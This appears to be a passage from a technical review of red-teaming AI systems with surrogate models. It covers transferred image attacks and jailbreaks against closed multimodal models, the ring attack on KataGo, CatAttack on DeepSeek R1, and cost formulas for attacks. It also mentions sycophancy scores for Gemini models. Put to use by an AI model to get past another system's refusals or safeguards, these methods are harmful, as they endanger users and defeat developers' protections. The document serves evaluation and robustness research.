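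Targeted attacks are easier to compare because later studies have mostly kept the same tests. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) still uses the 0.3 cut-off. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), whose targets include GPT-5.4, found that every attack scored lower as the keyword test became stricter. A tester who wants exact control over the description should therefore expect transfer rates far below the headline figures.

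### When nothing transfers

A target may be vulnerable even if a transfer attack fails, because the failure shows only that a particular search on particular surrogates did not find an input that works on it. Schaeffer and colleagues could check this because they had white-box access to all their models, and every model they attacked directly was easy to compromise. Models that resisted every transferred image were therefore just as vulnerable as the surrogates, though a tester limited to transfer attacks might have concluded that they were safe.

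In the misdescription results, the success rate depended heavily on the search method. With the same limit on pixel changes, the older attack succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-4o and the newer one 95%, so testing with only the older attack would have made GPT-4o look robust.

The failures on preference-trained language models are stronger evidence of robustness, because attacking those models directly often failed too. But Meade and colleagues used only one search method, with a 24-hour limit, and they do not rule out transferable triggers. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise do not rule out image attacks that transfer, and they say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones.

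Other kinds of attack have since had more success in overriding refusals. *PHANTOM* (2026) is a dataset of attacks that combine pictures and text. Its developers ran them unchanged on nine open models and six that they could access only through queries. Success varied widely by method and target. One method succeeded between 30% and 50% of the time across the models, while another was particularly effective on two of them and less so on the open ones. Testing with a single method could easily miss a weakness that another would reveal, so after a failed transfer attack, trying a different kind of attack may be more useful than running the same search for longer.

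## Chess: what direct probing of a superhuman engine finds

A tester who can query the target many times doesn't need a surrogate. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) searched for errors directly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. They mostly gave Leela 400 search nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela is still among the strongest engines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3444 for Leela and 3652 for its rival Stockfish.

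### Showing an error without knowing the right answer

The rules of chess sometimes guarantee that two positions have the same value. If Leela evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if the positions are too difficult for any person to evaluate reliably. Fluri and colleagues call this test a consistency check.

Leela's evaluation predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss, through 0 for a draw, to 1 for a certain win. Suppose two positions have the same true value v, and Leela evaluates them at e₁ and e₂. Then

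|e₁ − v| + |e₂ − v| ≥ |e₁ − e₂|

so at least one evaluation is off by half the gap or more, whatever v is. The check can't tell which one, and it misses any error that Leela makes equally in both positions.

Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value of the game.
- **Board transformation.** Pawns and castling are the only things in chess that depend on the direction of the board. Without them, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
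- **Position mirroring.** White and Black exchange set-ups, and the turn passes to the other side. The player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended move.** Leela's evaluation assumes the best play from both sides, so playing the move it considers best should leave the evaluation almost unchanged. A tiny change is normal as the game gets closer to its end, and the researchers don't count it as a failure.

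After a forced or recommended move, it is the opponent's turn, so an evaluation of 0.4 should become −0.4.

In one position from a master-level game, Leela fails the recommended-move check. Black is to move, and Leela recommends moving a rook to the square e8. It gives Black a 68% chance of winning before the move and 0% after it, which can't both be right if the move is Black's best. A person can work out the mistake in this case, because the rook move lets White force checkmate. The check exposed the blunder without anyone having to know what Black should have played.

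### How often Leela failed

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from a database of master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for board transformations they generated 200,000 random pawnless positions, giving each side the same four pieces. The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than each threshold.

| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 1.0 |
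|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a gap of 0.5 means Leela's estimate of the winning chance changed by 25 percentage points. Larger gaps were rare, but with so many positions, random sampling still found about 180 on rotated or reflected boards, 120 after recommended moves and 40 after forced moves.

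Board transformations had more chances to fail than the other checks because the researchers compared eight versions of each board and recorded the largest gap. Mirroring caused the fewest failures, probably because Leela always evaluates from the side of the player to move. A position and its mirrored version may therefore give the network nearly identical inputs.

Stockfish, set to match Leela's playing strength, also failed all four checks. Its gaps exceeded 0.5 in 0.8% to 1.8% of positions, depending on the check. Stockfish more readily rates a win as certain, which widens the gaps, so they don't show that it is less reliable than Leela.

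### Random search and adversarial search

Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and scored each one by the difference between Leela's evaluations before and after rotating the board by 180°. It kept the boards with the largest differences, swapped pieces between pairs of them and made small random changes, such as moving a piece to an empty square. It repeated these steps for at most 20 generations, then started again with new boards. The search uses Leela's evaluations but not its weights or gradients.

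The researchers gave Leela 1,600 visits and let each method examine 50,000 boards. Random search found about 25 gaps above 0.5, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found about 100, 250 and 150. Random search found about 5 gaps above 0.75, and the genetic algorithm runs found about 45, 100 and 40.

Fluri and colleagues describe this as up to nine times as many failures. The counts from their second run suggest a factor of about 20, but both ratios are uncertain because random search found so few large gaps. The genetic algorithm's count may also include similar failures more than once, because the algorithm derives new boards from earlier ones and sometimes rotates a board by 180°, which produces the same pair of positions again. A tester who wants many different failures would gain less from it than these counts suggest.

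### What made direct probing affordable

All the Leela experiments took 73.5 days on one graphics processor, or about nine days on the researchers' eight. The four main checks alone needed roughly 4 million evaluations, so the average evaluation took less than two seconds. At $300 each, as in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, these evaluations would have cost about $1.2 billion.

Because Leela is open source, the researchers could run it on their own machines, set the number of visits and switch off features that make its results vary. This slowed Leela down, but it meant that a large gap was very unlikely to be random variation. Language models are harder to test this way. When Fluri and colleagues checked GPT-4's forecasts of future events, they had to repeat identical questions to find out how much of the inconsistency was random. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large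 violations.

The checks were also automatic. A program can compare two evaluations with almost no compute, but each check requires at least two queries, and a board transformation requires eight. Someone still has to establish that the two inputs are equivalent, which is harder outside games.

Similar checks can work without access to a model's internals. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate 500 chess positions and the same positions rotated by 180°. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. In 818 answers, a model rejected a legal rotated position by wrongly stating that one side had more than one king. The researchers queried each position only once, so some of the smaller disagreements between evaluations may be random.

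### A low-visit Leela as a surrogate for a high-visit one

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of visits. They did not test whether failures found with few visits carry over to Leela with many, but a tester who wanted to find out would start from their failure rates.

| Visits | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
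| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. An eightfold increase in visits, from 400 to 3,200, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. At that rate, halving the failures takes two to four times as many visits.

These rates don't show whether the same positions fail at both settings, which determines how useful the surrogate is. Gaps above 0.25 occurred in 0.5% of positions with 100 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. If every position that failed with 3,200 visits also failed with 100, the transfer rate would be 6%, and the tester would need about 17 candidates to find one failure, compared with about 3,300 random positions. If the failures at the two settings were unrelated, the transfer rate would be 0.03%, the same as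 the base failure rate, and the surrogate would be useless.

The recommended-move check also complicates the question. With more visits, Leela may recommend a different move, so the tester is no longer comparing the same two positions and the original failure disappears. Board transformations avoid this problem, and their failures seem to persist with more search. Between 400 and 1,600 visits, gaps above 0.25 fell only from 0.6% to 0.4% of boards, while for recommended moves they fell from 0.2% to 0.06%. Rotated boards would therefore be a sensible place to try a low-visit surrogate. Fluri and colleagues released the positions they analysed along with Leela's scores, so someone could probably measure the overlap between settings without running the engine again. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tested attacks across visit settings in Go, but with whole games rather than single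 positions.

There is better evidence about Leela's network without search, and it suggests that most of the network's failures would not transfer to the full engine. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares the two on chess puzzles. The network alone solved 88.6%, and Leela with 400 rounds of search solved 99.6%. Even if the network also failed every puzzle that the full engine failed, only 3.5% of the network's failures would have transferred. That would still be about nine times the full engine's base failure rate of 0.4%.

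*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) helps to explain why so few of these failures could persist. The paper collects 8,648 puzzles in which the right move emerged in the middle layers of Leela's network, but the final layers, which favour safer play, replaced it with another. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own evaluation was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. A search compares these evaluations, so it can correct the mistake. The paper reports that the search used in Leela's training would put almost all its weight on the right move.

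### The same positions at different search depths

The closest later test of whether inconsistencies persist used Stockfish rather than Leela. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2023 study by Méndez and colleagues, who had found many inconsistencies when Stockfish searched ten half-moves ahead. Inconsistencies appeared and disappeared as the new study varied this depth. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns but gave the same side a 2.17-pawn lead in the mirrored position. At depths 19 and 21, the two evaluations agreed within the researchers' tolerance, so a surrogate searching just one half-move less deeply than the target would have missed that failure.

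An overall failure rate can hide such changes. On the original study's positions, which included random positions and puzzles, doubling the search depth to 20 slightly reduced failures on some checks and increased them on others. On positions from real games, failures became much rarer. The researchers also had the engine search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the inconsistencies disappeared beyond some depth. If that holds generally, candidates found with a shallow search will rarely transfer to a target that searches deeply enough.

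Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. This order is arbitrary at first, and mirroring the board changes it. Stockfish skips lines that look irrelevant given what it has already examined, so a different order can lead to a different evaluation. Forcing the same order on both boards removed 95.4% of the differences on random positions at depth 10, but only 10% at depth 20.

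They conclude that the inconsistencies are a normal result of how engines search, and that these checks are not yet an effective way to find real faults in Stockfish. This is convincing for small gaps, and for large gaps between two evaluations that both show a clear win. But in a real game an engine has to stop searching, and a gap at that point can reveal a losing move, as the rook move to e8 shows. A tester should therefore fix the target's search setting in advance and count only failures at that setting.

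Endgames allow a stricter test, because databases called tablebases contain the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used them to measure the errors of Leela's network alone and of the full engine in endgames with three or four pieces. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish and Leela in the same way. Matching the positions that the network gets wrong with those the full engine gets wrong would give a transfer rate directly. It would also include errors that consistency checks miss because the engine is wrong by the same amount in both of the positions being compared.

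## What decides whether a surrogate saves queries on the target

Querying Leela is cheap enough that attackers can search for its failures directly. When a target costs more to query, a surrogate saves money only if its candidates make the target fail often enough that the savings on target queries exceed the cost of searching the surrogate.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that finding one candidate takes n surrogate queries at a price of s each, and trying it on the target costs t. If the target fails on a share q of the candidates, the tester needs 1/q of them on average for each failure, at a total cost of (ns + t)/q. Searching on the target itself costs t/p per failure, where p is the share of direct attempts that succeed. The surrogate is cheaper when

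(ns + t)/q < t/p

which rearranges to

ns/t < q/p − 1

The left side is the effort of finding a candidate, measured in target queries. If finding one takes as much effort as four target queries, the candidate has to succeed more than five times as often as a direct attempt.

When q is lower than p, the right side is negative, so even a free surrogate wastes money. This happened with one of the driving systems that Sorokin and colleagues tested, where q was 6.5% and p was about 15%.

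The humanoid experiment is at the other extreme. Uesato and colleagues scored 10,000 starting poses before each run, and q was about 3,300 times p, so the scoring would have been worthwhile even if it had taken as long as 3,000 runs. Their timings suggest that it took about as long as three. A random episode averaged 2.5 seconds, and a guided one took about 11, including the scoring.

The condition leaves out one-time work, such as the 70 minutes spent training the humanoid predictor. This work is worthwhile if the tester wants enough failures. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), training the substitute for Amazon's classifier took 800 queries to the target, which then misclassified 96% of the altered images. A tester who submitted ordinary digits instead would see a failure about every 12 queries, so the substitute would save queries only after about 70 failures. Compared with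 a direct attack that needed 100 queries per image, it would save queries after nine.

### CatAttack as a worked example

Rajeev and colleagues tried up to 20 altered versions of each of 1,618 problems on V3 to obtain 574 candidates. That is at most 32,360 V3 queries, or 56 per candidate. R1 failed on 20% of the candidates, or about 9.5% after the check by hand, and its ordinary error rate was 1.5%. With the raw figure, the condition is

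56 s/t < 0.20/0.015 − 1 ≈ 12.3

so the surrogate pays if an R1 query costs more than about 5 V3 queries. With the checked figure, the right side falls to 5.3 and the threshold rises to about 11. The table shows how the threshold changes if direct attempts on R1 succeed more often.

| Success rate of direct attempts on R1 | Threshold with q = 20% | Threshold with q = 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (ordinary error rate) | 5 V3 queries | 11 V3 queries |
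| 5% | 19 V3 queries | 62 V3 queries |
| 10% | 56 V3 queries | The surrogate never pays |

The paper gives no prices, but R1 used 2,346 and 5,602 tokens to answer two unaltered problems. If V3 had answered each in 500 tokens at the same price per token, an R1 query would have cost as much as about 5 V3 queries for the first problem and 11 for the second. On those assumptions, CatAttack roughly broke even.

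The 1.5% is an unreliable estimate of p. It comes from a different set of 225 problems, and R1's error rate on the original 2,000 may be higher or lower. It also counts only ordinary errors, whereas a tester with direct access to R1 would probably run the same adversarial search on R1 itself. Nobody seems to have reported how often that search succeeds.

There are two rough ways to guess p. The first uses V3, where about one attempt in 56 produced a wrong answer. If R1 were equally hard to mislead, the threshold with the raw figure would be between 5 and 6 V3 queries. The second uses chess, where the genetic algorithm found 4 to 10 times as many large gaps as random search. A similar improvement over R1's ordinary error rate would give a p of 6% to 15%, and the surrogate would then save little or nothing.

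The calculation also leaves out the attacker and judge models. If their calls together cost as much as V3's answer, the thresholds of 5 and 11 rise to about 9 and 21. A direct adversarial search on R1 would need the same calls, so the omission matters most when the alternative is waiting for ordinary errors. The calculation omits the manual check too, and solving altered problems one by one may well have cost more than all of V3's answers.

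### Screening ordinary inputs

If the tester uses V3 only to pick out difficult problems, without altering them, the condition becomes simpler. Let f be the surrogate's failure rate on ordinary inputs and r the share of the target's failures that the surrogate also fails. Each candidate takes 1/f surrogate queries to find, and the target fails on rp/f of the candidates. Substituting these for n and q gives

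s/t < r − f

The target's failure rate cancels out, so screening can save queries even when failures are rare. Whether it does depends on how many of those failures the surrogate identifies.

V3 missed 19% of the original problems. If it also misses half of the problems that R1 misses, screening saves money once an R1 query costs more than about three times as much as a V3 query, a lower threshold than for the full attack. Screening also leaves the problems unchanged, so nobody has to check that their meaning is the same. But it would not find errors that only misleading text can cause.

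The same condition sets a threshold for the untested idea of using a low-visit Leela as a surrogate. If compute is proportional to visits, a query at 100 visits takes 1/32 as much as one at 3,200. At 100 visits, 0.5% of positions had gaps above 0.25. Screening every position at 100 visits and rechecking only those 0.5% at 3,200 would therefore take about 3.6% of the compute needed to check every position at 3,200. Screening would save compute per gap found if it caught more than that share of the gaps that remain at 3,200 visits, which is a low threshold.

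For the parking agent that Xu and colleagues tested, the training record caught about 70% of the final agent's failures, and the failure rate in the record was 2.6%. Screening with a surrogate that had the same two rates would be worthwhile even if each of its runs took two-thirds of the resources of a run of the final agent.

### Trying the surrogate first

A tester can use both the surrogate and direct search. Trying a transferred candidate uses one target query, and *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that a failed candidate is still a useful starting point for a direct search on the target. Of three ways to combine the two methods, only this one helped generally.

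Suya and colleagues measured the savings on image classifiers, using an ensemble of four surrogates. Square Attack, a direct method, needed an average of 2,317 target queries per image. Trying adversarial images made on the surrogates first, and running Square Attack only when they failed, reduced the average to 117. About 95% of the images must have transferred immediately, assuming that the failed candidates didn't help the direct search and that the remaining images were typical in how many queries they needed.

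If a direct search takes D queries per input, trying a candidate first costs ns + t and saves Dt with probability q. This lowers the expected cost when ns/t + 1 is less than qD, which is the earlier break-even condition with p = 1/D. If D is 2,317 and the surrogate costs almost nothing, a transfer rate of 1 in 2,300 is enough. If the candidate fails, the tester loses only one target query per input, plus the cost of the surrogate search.

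The running time of that search is not always negligible, and Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons between attacks should count it. They also found that stopping the search early can save time but make the attack much less successful on the target. Their attacks succeeded on the surrogates almost at once, but the success rate on the target kept rising long afterwards, in one case from under 20% to nearly 80%.

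More search on the surrogate is worthwhile as long as it raises q by a larger percentage than it raises ns + t. When target queries are expensive, even a small gain in q justifies a lot of extra searching. But against one hardened classifier, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving on the surrogates.

CatAttack stopped at V3's first wrong answer. Running each of the 574 successful versions on V3 twice more would have added less than 6% to the V3 queries and shown which wrong answers were flukes before R1 was queried.

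### The cases compared

Go shows how differently the results of one search can transfer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine at the time. The attacking program, called an adversary, learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo that examined up to 131,072 positions per move. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The adversary loses to amateur players, so it beats KataGo by exploiting this weakness, not by playing well.

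The researchers also tried the adversary on two other Go engines, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The table compares the Go results with those of the other cases.

| Target | Surrogate | What transferred | Target queries | Success rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's digit classifier | Substitute trained on the target's labels | Altered images | 800 for training, then 1 per image | 96% | About 8% |
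| Four ready-made image services | Networks trained on public images | Altered images | 1 per image | 6–23% | Unknown |
| Simulated car | Predictor trained on earlier versions' failures | Ranking of tracks | 5 per failure | 20% | 0.1% |
| Simulated humanoid | Predictor trained on earlier versions' failures | Ranking of poses | 33 per failure | 3% | 0.0009% |
| KataGo with 10 million visits | KataGo with fewer visits | Trained adversary | 50 games | 72% | Near zero |
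| Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | KataGo | Trained adversary | 1 game per attempt | 6.1% and 3.5% | Near zero |
| KataGo bot on a public server | KataGo | Strategy, played by a human expert | 1 game per attempt | Over 90% | Near zero |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | Altered problems | 574 | 20%, or about 10% after checking | 1.5% on other problems |
| GPT-4o, describing pictures | Three versions of CLIP | Altered pictures | 1 per picture | 95% | At most 2%, with an older attack |
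| Open vision-language models, jailbreaks | Other open models | Altered pictures | 1 per request | No increase, except on near-copies | Score with an unaltered picture |
| Leela Chess Zero | None (direct search) | Nothing | 50,000 boards | 0.2–0.5% | 0.05% for random boards |

Nobody measured a baseline for the Go games, but without the attack, a program that loses to amateurs would almost never beat these engines, and neither would a human expert.

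The success rates are a poor measure of how many queries a surrogate saves. The humanoid predictor's 3% is a far larger improvement on its baseline than R1's 20% is on its own. The 23% for the image-service surrogates doesn't establish that they saved any queries, because Mao and colleagues counted base failures as successes.

### Why the results differ

How many queries a surrogate saves depends in large part on how similar it is to the target. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of substitutes trained on a target's labels correlate with the target's gradients. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks become much less successful when the surrogate's data no longer overlaps with the target's.

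In Go, an attack on KataGo's final network also worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack on that early version failed against both later versions.

The surrogate has to resemble the target in whatever part produces the failure. General similarity doesn't always predict transfer. For example, jailbreak images failed to transfer between models with identical starting weights. A tester often doesn't know which part matters until some attacks have transferred.

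Extra search on the target had less effect in Go than the chess results suggest. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so training against that setting would have been infeasible, but the lower settings served as an effective surrogate.

An earlier adversary held up less well against search. It had trained only against KataGo without search and won 99.9% of those games by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Against KataGo with just 8 visits, it won 15% of its games, or 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, which took much more computation. The later adversary's training raised KataGo's visits in stages, which probably led the adversary to a weakness that search does not easily correct.

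It also matters whether an attack is transferred as a trained program or as a strategy a person can learn. The trained adversary uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies when planning its moves, so it often mispredicted the replies of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned the ring strategy well enough to use it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

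Since that bot ran KataGo, the 90% can't be compared directly with the adversary's 6.1% against Leela Zero. But he also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo and two more Go engines, FineArt and Sai. A person can adjust the strategy to whatever the opponent does.

CatAttack's more general version did worse, although most of the gap probably came from the choice of problems. Its sentences were also fixed, while the Go strategy lets the player decide the details.

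Defences can quickly make a set of candidate attacks useless. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new network at only 32 visits. A tester who had trained the adversary on an older version and tried it on this one would have seen a transfer rate near zero.

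Further training against the hardened networks restored some of its success, to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, and it still used a variant of the ring attack. This training took 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as the original training. That much training would be unaffordable against a target that costs hundreds of dollars a run.

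## Whether surrogates could replace direct testing of superhuman systems

Whether a surrogate can replace direct testing depends on what the tester wants to learn. Showing that a failure exists takes only one failing run of the target, so the tester can do nearly all of the searching on a surrogate. Surrogates can also help to choose which inputs to test on the target, as they did with the simulated humanoid. It is much harder to give assurance that failures are rare, because that requires many runs of the target without a failure.

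### Attacks carried from an open system to a closed one

The Go experiments are the best evidence that a surrogate can expose a failure in a superhuman system. Go players had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis engine since 2019, but apparently nobody exploited its weakness to the ring attack until a trained adversary found it. Finding the attack required an engine the adversary could query freely, but transferring it to other engines did not require their weights, their network's outputs, or many of their games to learn from. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* therefore suggests that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and use it on a closed one. Players have since done roughly this with Tencent's Go engine FineArt, whose weights are unpublished.

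However, most of these attacks transferred from a stronger system to a weaker one. KataGo had beaten both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training, about 3% of what its latest network received. Someone testing a superhuman system will usually have only weaker surrogates. The ring attack did transfer from KataGo with few visits to KataGo with many, but both used the same network.

Developers are better placed, because they have smaller models of the same family and earlier versions of the target itself. *CritICL* (2026) finds that failure modes are consistent across model sizes. It suggests that this may be partly because models in a family usually share an architecture, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and training procedures, and a larger model can become more capable while keeping the failure modes these produce. The paper leaves testing this causal link for future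 work.

### Shared errors across language models

An outside tester would benefit more from evidence that models from different developers make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score for multiple-choice questions called CAPA. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the score counts only agreement beyond that:

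κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The term c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on about 81% of ten-option questions if they were independent, which gives a κ of 0. If they agree on 90%, κ is about 0.47.

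Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But they compared models of about equal accuracy, and a surrogate is usually weaker than its target.

Another of their experiments comes closer to what a tester needs. They trained small language models (1 to 3 billion parameters) and larger ones (7 to 9 billion) on the correct answers to 15 tasks. On average, the small models reached 79.2% accuracy and the larger ones 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2% of questions. These averages imply that the small models missed about 79% of the questions that the larger ones missed, but only 21% of all questions. By the condition for screening ordinary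 inputs, screening with a small model would reduce the total cost of queries if a query to it cost less than about 58% of a query to the larger one. This is a favourable case because both models had trained on the same tasks. Any question with a wrong reference answer would also tend to count as a shared failure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

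When two models both got a question wrong, they were most likely to give the same wrong answer if both were accurate models. In the regression for Helm, two models from different companies give the same answer on 74% of the questions they both get wrong if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The figure falls to about 58% if one model is a standard deviation above average and the other is a standard deviation below. A tester with a strong target should therefore prefer a strong surrogate, even if it costs more.

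Developers' names don't reliably show how similar two models are. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

These agreement rates are weak evidence of how many of a target's failures a surrogate would find, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. They also depend partly on the questions, since even unrelated models will often choose the same wrong option if it is especially plausible.

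Tieman and Markou (2026) address both problems in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair of models, they took the questions that at least one model got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for the models' error rates and for how strongly each question's wrong options attracted other models. On the resulting scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Even dissimilar models therefore share failures more often than chance, but the effect is modest.

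Their measure of similarity could help a tester choose a surrogate. It compares models' answers to open-ended prompts by how much better a program compresses two answers together than separately, after adjusting for which characters the answers contain. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. Similarity in meaning by itself barely predicted shared errors.

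The method needs no access to a model's weights, but the relationship is weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The method also used 50 answers from each model to each of 100 prompts, which is affordable for a chatbot but would cost $1.5 million for a target at $300 a run.

How much models' errors overlap also depends on the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculation problems and found that correctness correlated at about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models. If two models each missed 40% of the problems, these correlations would mean that each missed between 63% and 79% of the problems the other missed.

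*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the figure for people comes from earlier research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference between models and people.

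### Failures that only stronger models have

A surrogate that shares most of the target's failures will still miss some, possibly including those that matter most in a superhuman system. A failure can depend on an ability the surrogate lacks. For instance, R1 failed 25 convoluted questions by reasoning at length, but GPT-4o handled all of them.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another example, a task called hindsight neglect, in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. The examples in the prompt are correct, but every good bet in them won and every bad one lost, so a model could wrongly learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Small models score about the same as random guessing, while models trained with more than about 10²² computing operations score below it.

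A plausible reason is that a model must be good at learning from examples before misleading examples can lower its accuracy. A small surrogate would also get many of these questions wrong, but roughly at random, so testers could not use its errors to detect the target's weakness or find the questions that trigger it.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds such reversals, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones, on only 7.7% of benchmark problems. It attributes them to the way prompts affect large models, not to a lack of ability, and disputes the usual assumption that a small model is a degraded version of a large one. These failures still matter to a tester if people use similar prompts.

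The surrogate's settings can matter as well as its size. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) collected cases in which a larger vision-language model did worse than a smaller one from the same family when both answered directly, then had both models reason step by step. Across eight benchmarks, the larger model still did worse in 94 of 372 cases and did better in 100. Its disadvantage persisted more often in tests of visual perception than in tests of knowledge. A developer who compares two models only on direct answers may therefore misjudge how they compare when they reason step by step.

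A smaller model from the same family can also give estimates that are too high or too low. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71, where higher is worse. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Using Flash as a surrogate would have underestimated Pro's sycophancy in generation 2.5 and slightly overestimated it in generation 3.0.

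All these studies compare existing models. If a new system is the first with some ability, no surrogate can show the failures that depend on that ability.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

Suppose a tester tries n candidates on the target and none makes it fail. If the trials are independent and each has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

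p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well for 50 trials or more. The table also shows what the trials would cost at $300 each.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $3,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $15,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $90,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $900,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | $900 million |

The limit is higher if the trials are not independent. Running ten candidates five times each on a deterministic target produces fifty trials but only ten independent results.

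The hardened version of KataGo won all 50 of its games against the ring adversary, but a 50-game test establishes little. With less search, the same network lost 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%. A tester who played only 50 games at that weaker setting would have had about a 5% chance of seeing no wins by the adversary.

The limit also applies only to the kind of candidate tried. To stop the adversary that made KataGo pass too soon, the Go researchers barred KataGo from passing until it could no longer change the result. That adversary lost all 1,000 of its games, so by the formula its chance of winning was at most 0.3%. But when the researchers ran the same training method on the protected engine, it produced the ring adversary, which won all 1,048 of its games against that engine playing without search.

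Training against a published attack can likewise make every transferred copy fail while variants still work. This happened with the ring attack, which worked again after the attacker was trained further, though each gain in win rate took more computation than it had for the original attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes it as plausible that much more defensive training would make exploiting KataGo require too much computation. Evidence of this would be reassuring, but it would have to come from computationally intensive searches against the hardened engine, not from failed copies of an old attack.

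A tester might still hope that failed candidates say something about how often the target fails in ordinary use. In the screening calculation, the surrogate failed on a share f of ordinary inputs and on a share r of the target's failures. If the target fails on a share q of the inputs picked out this way, its ordinary failure rate is

p = qf/r

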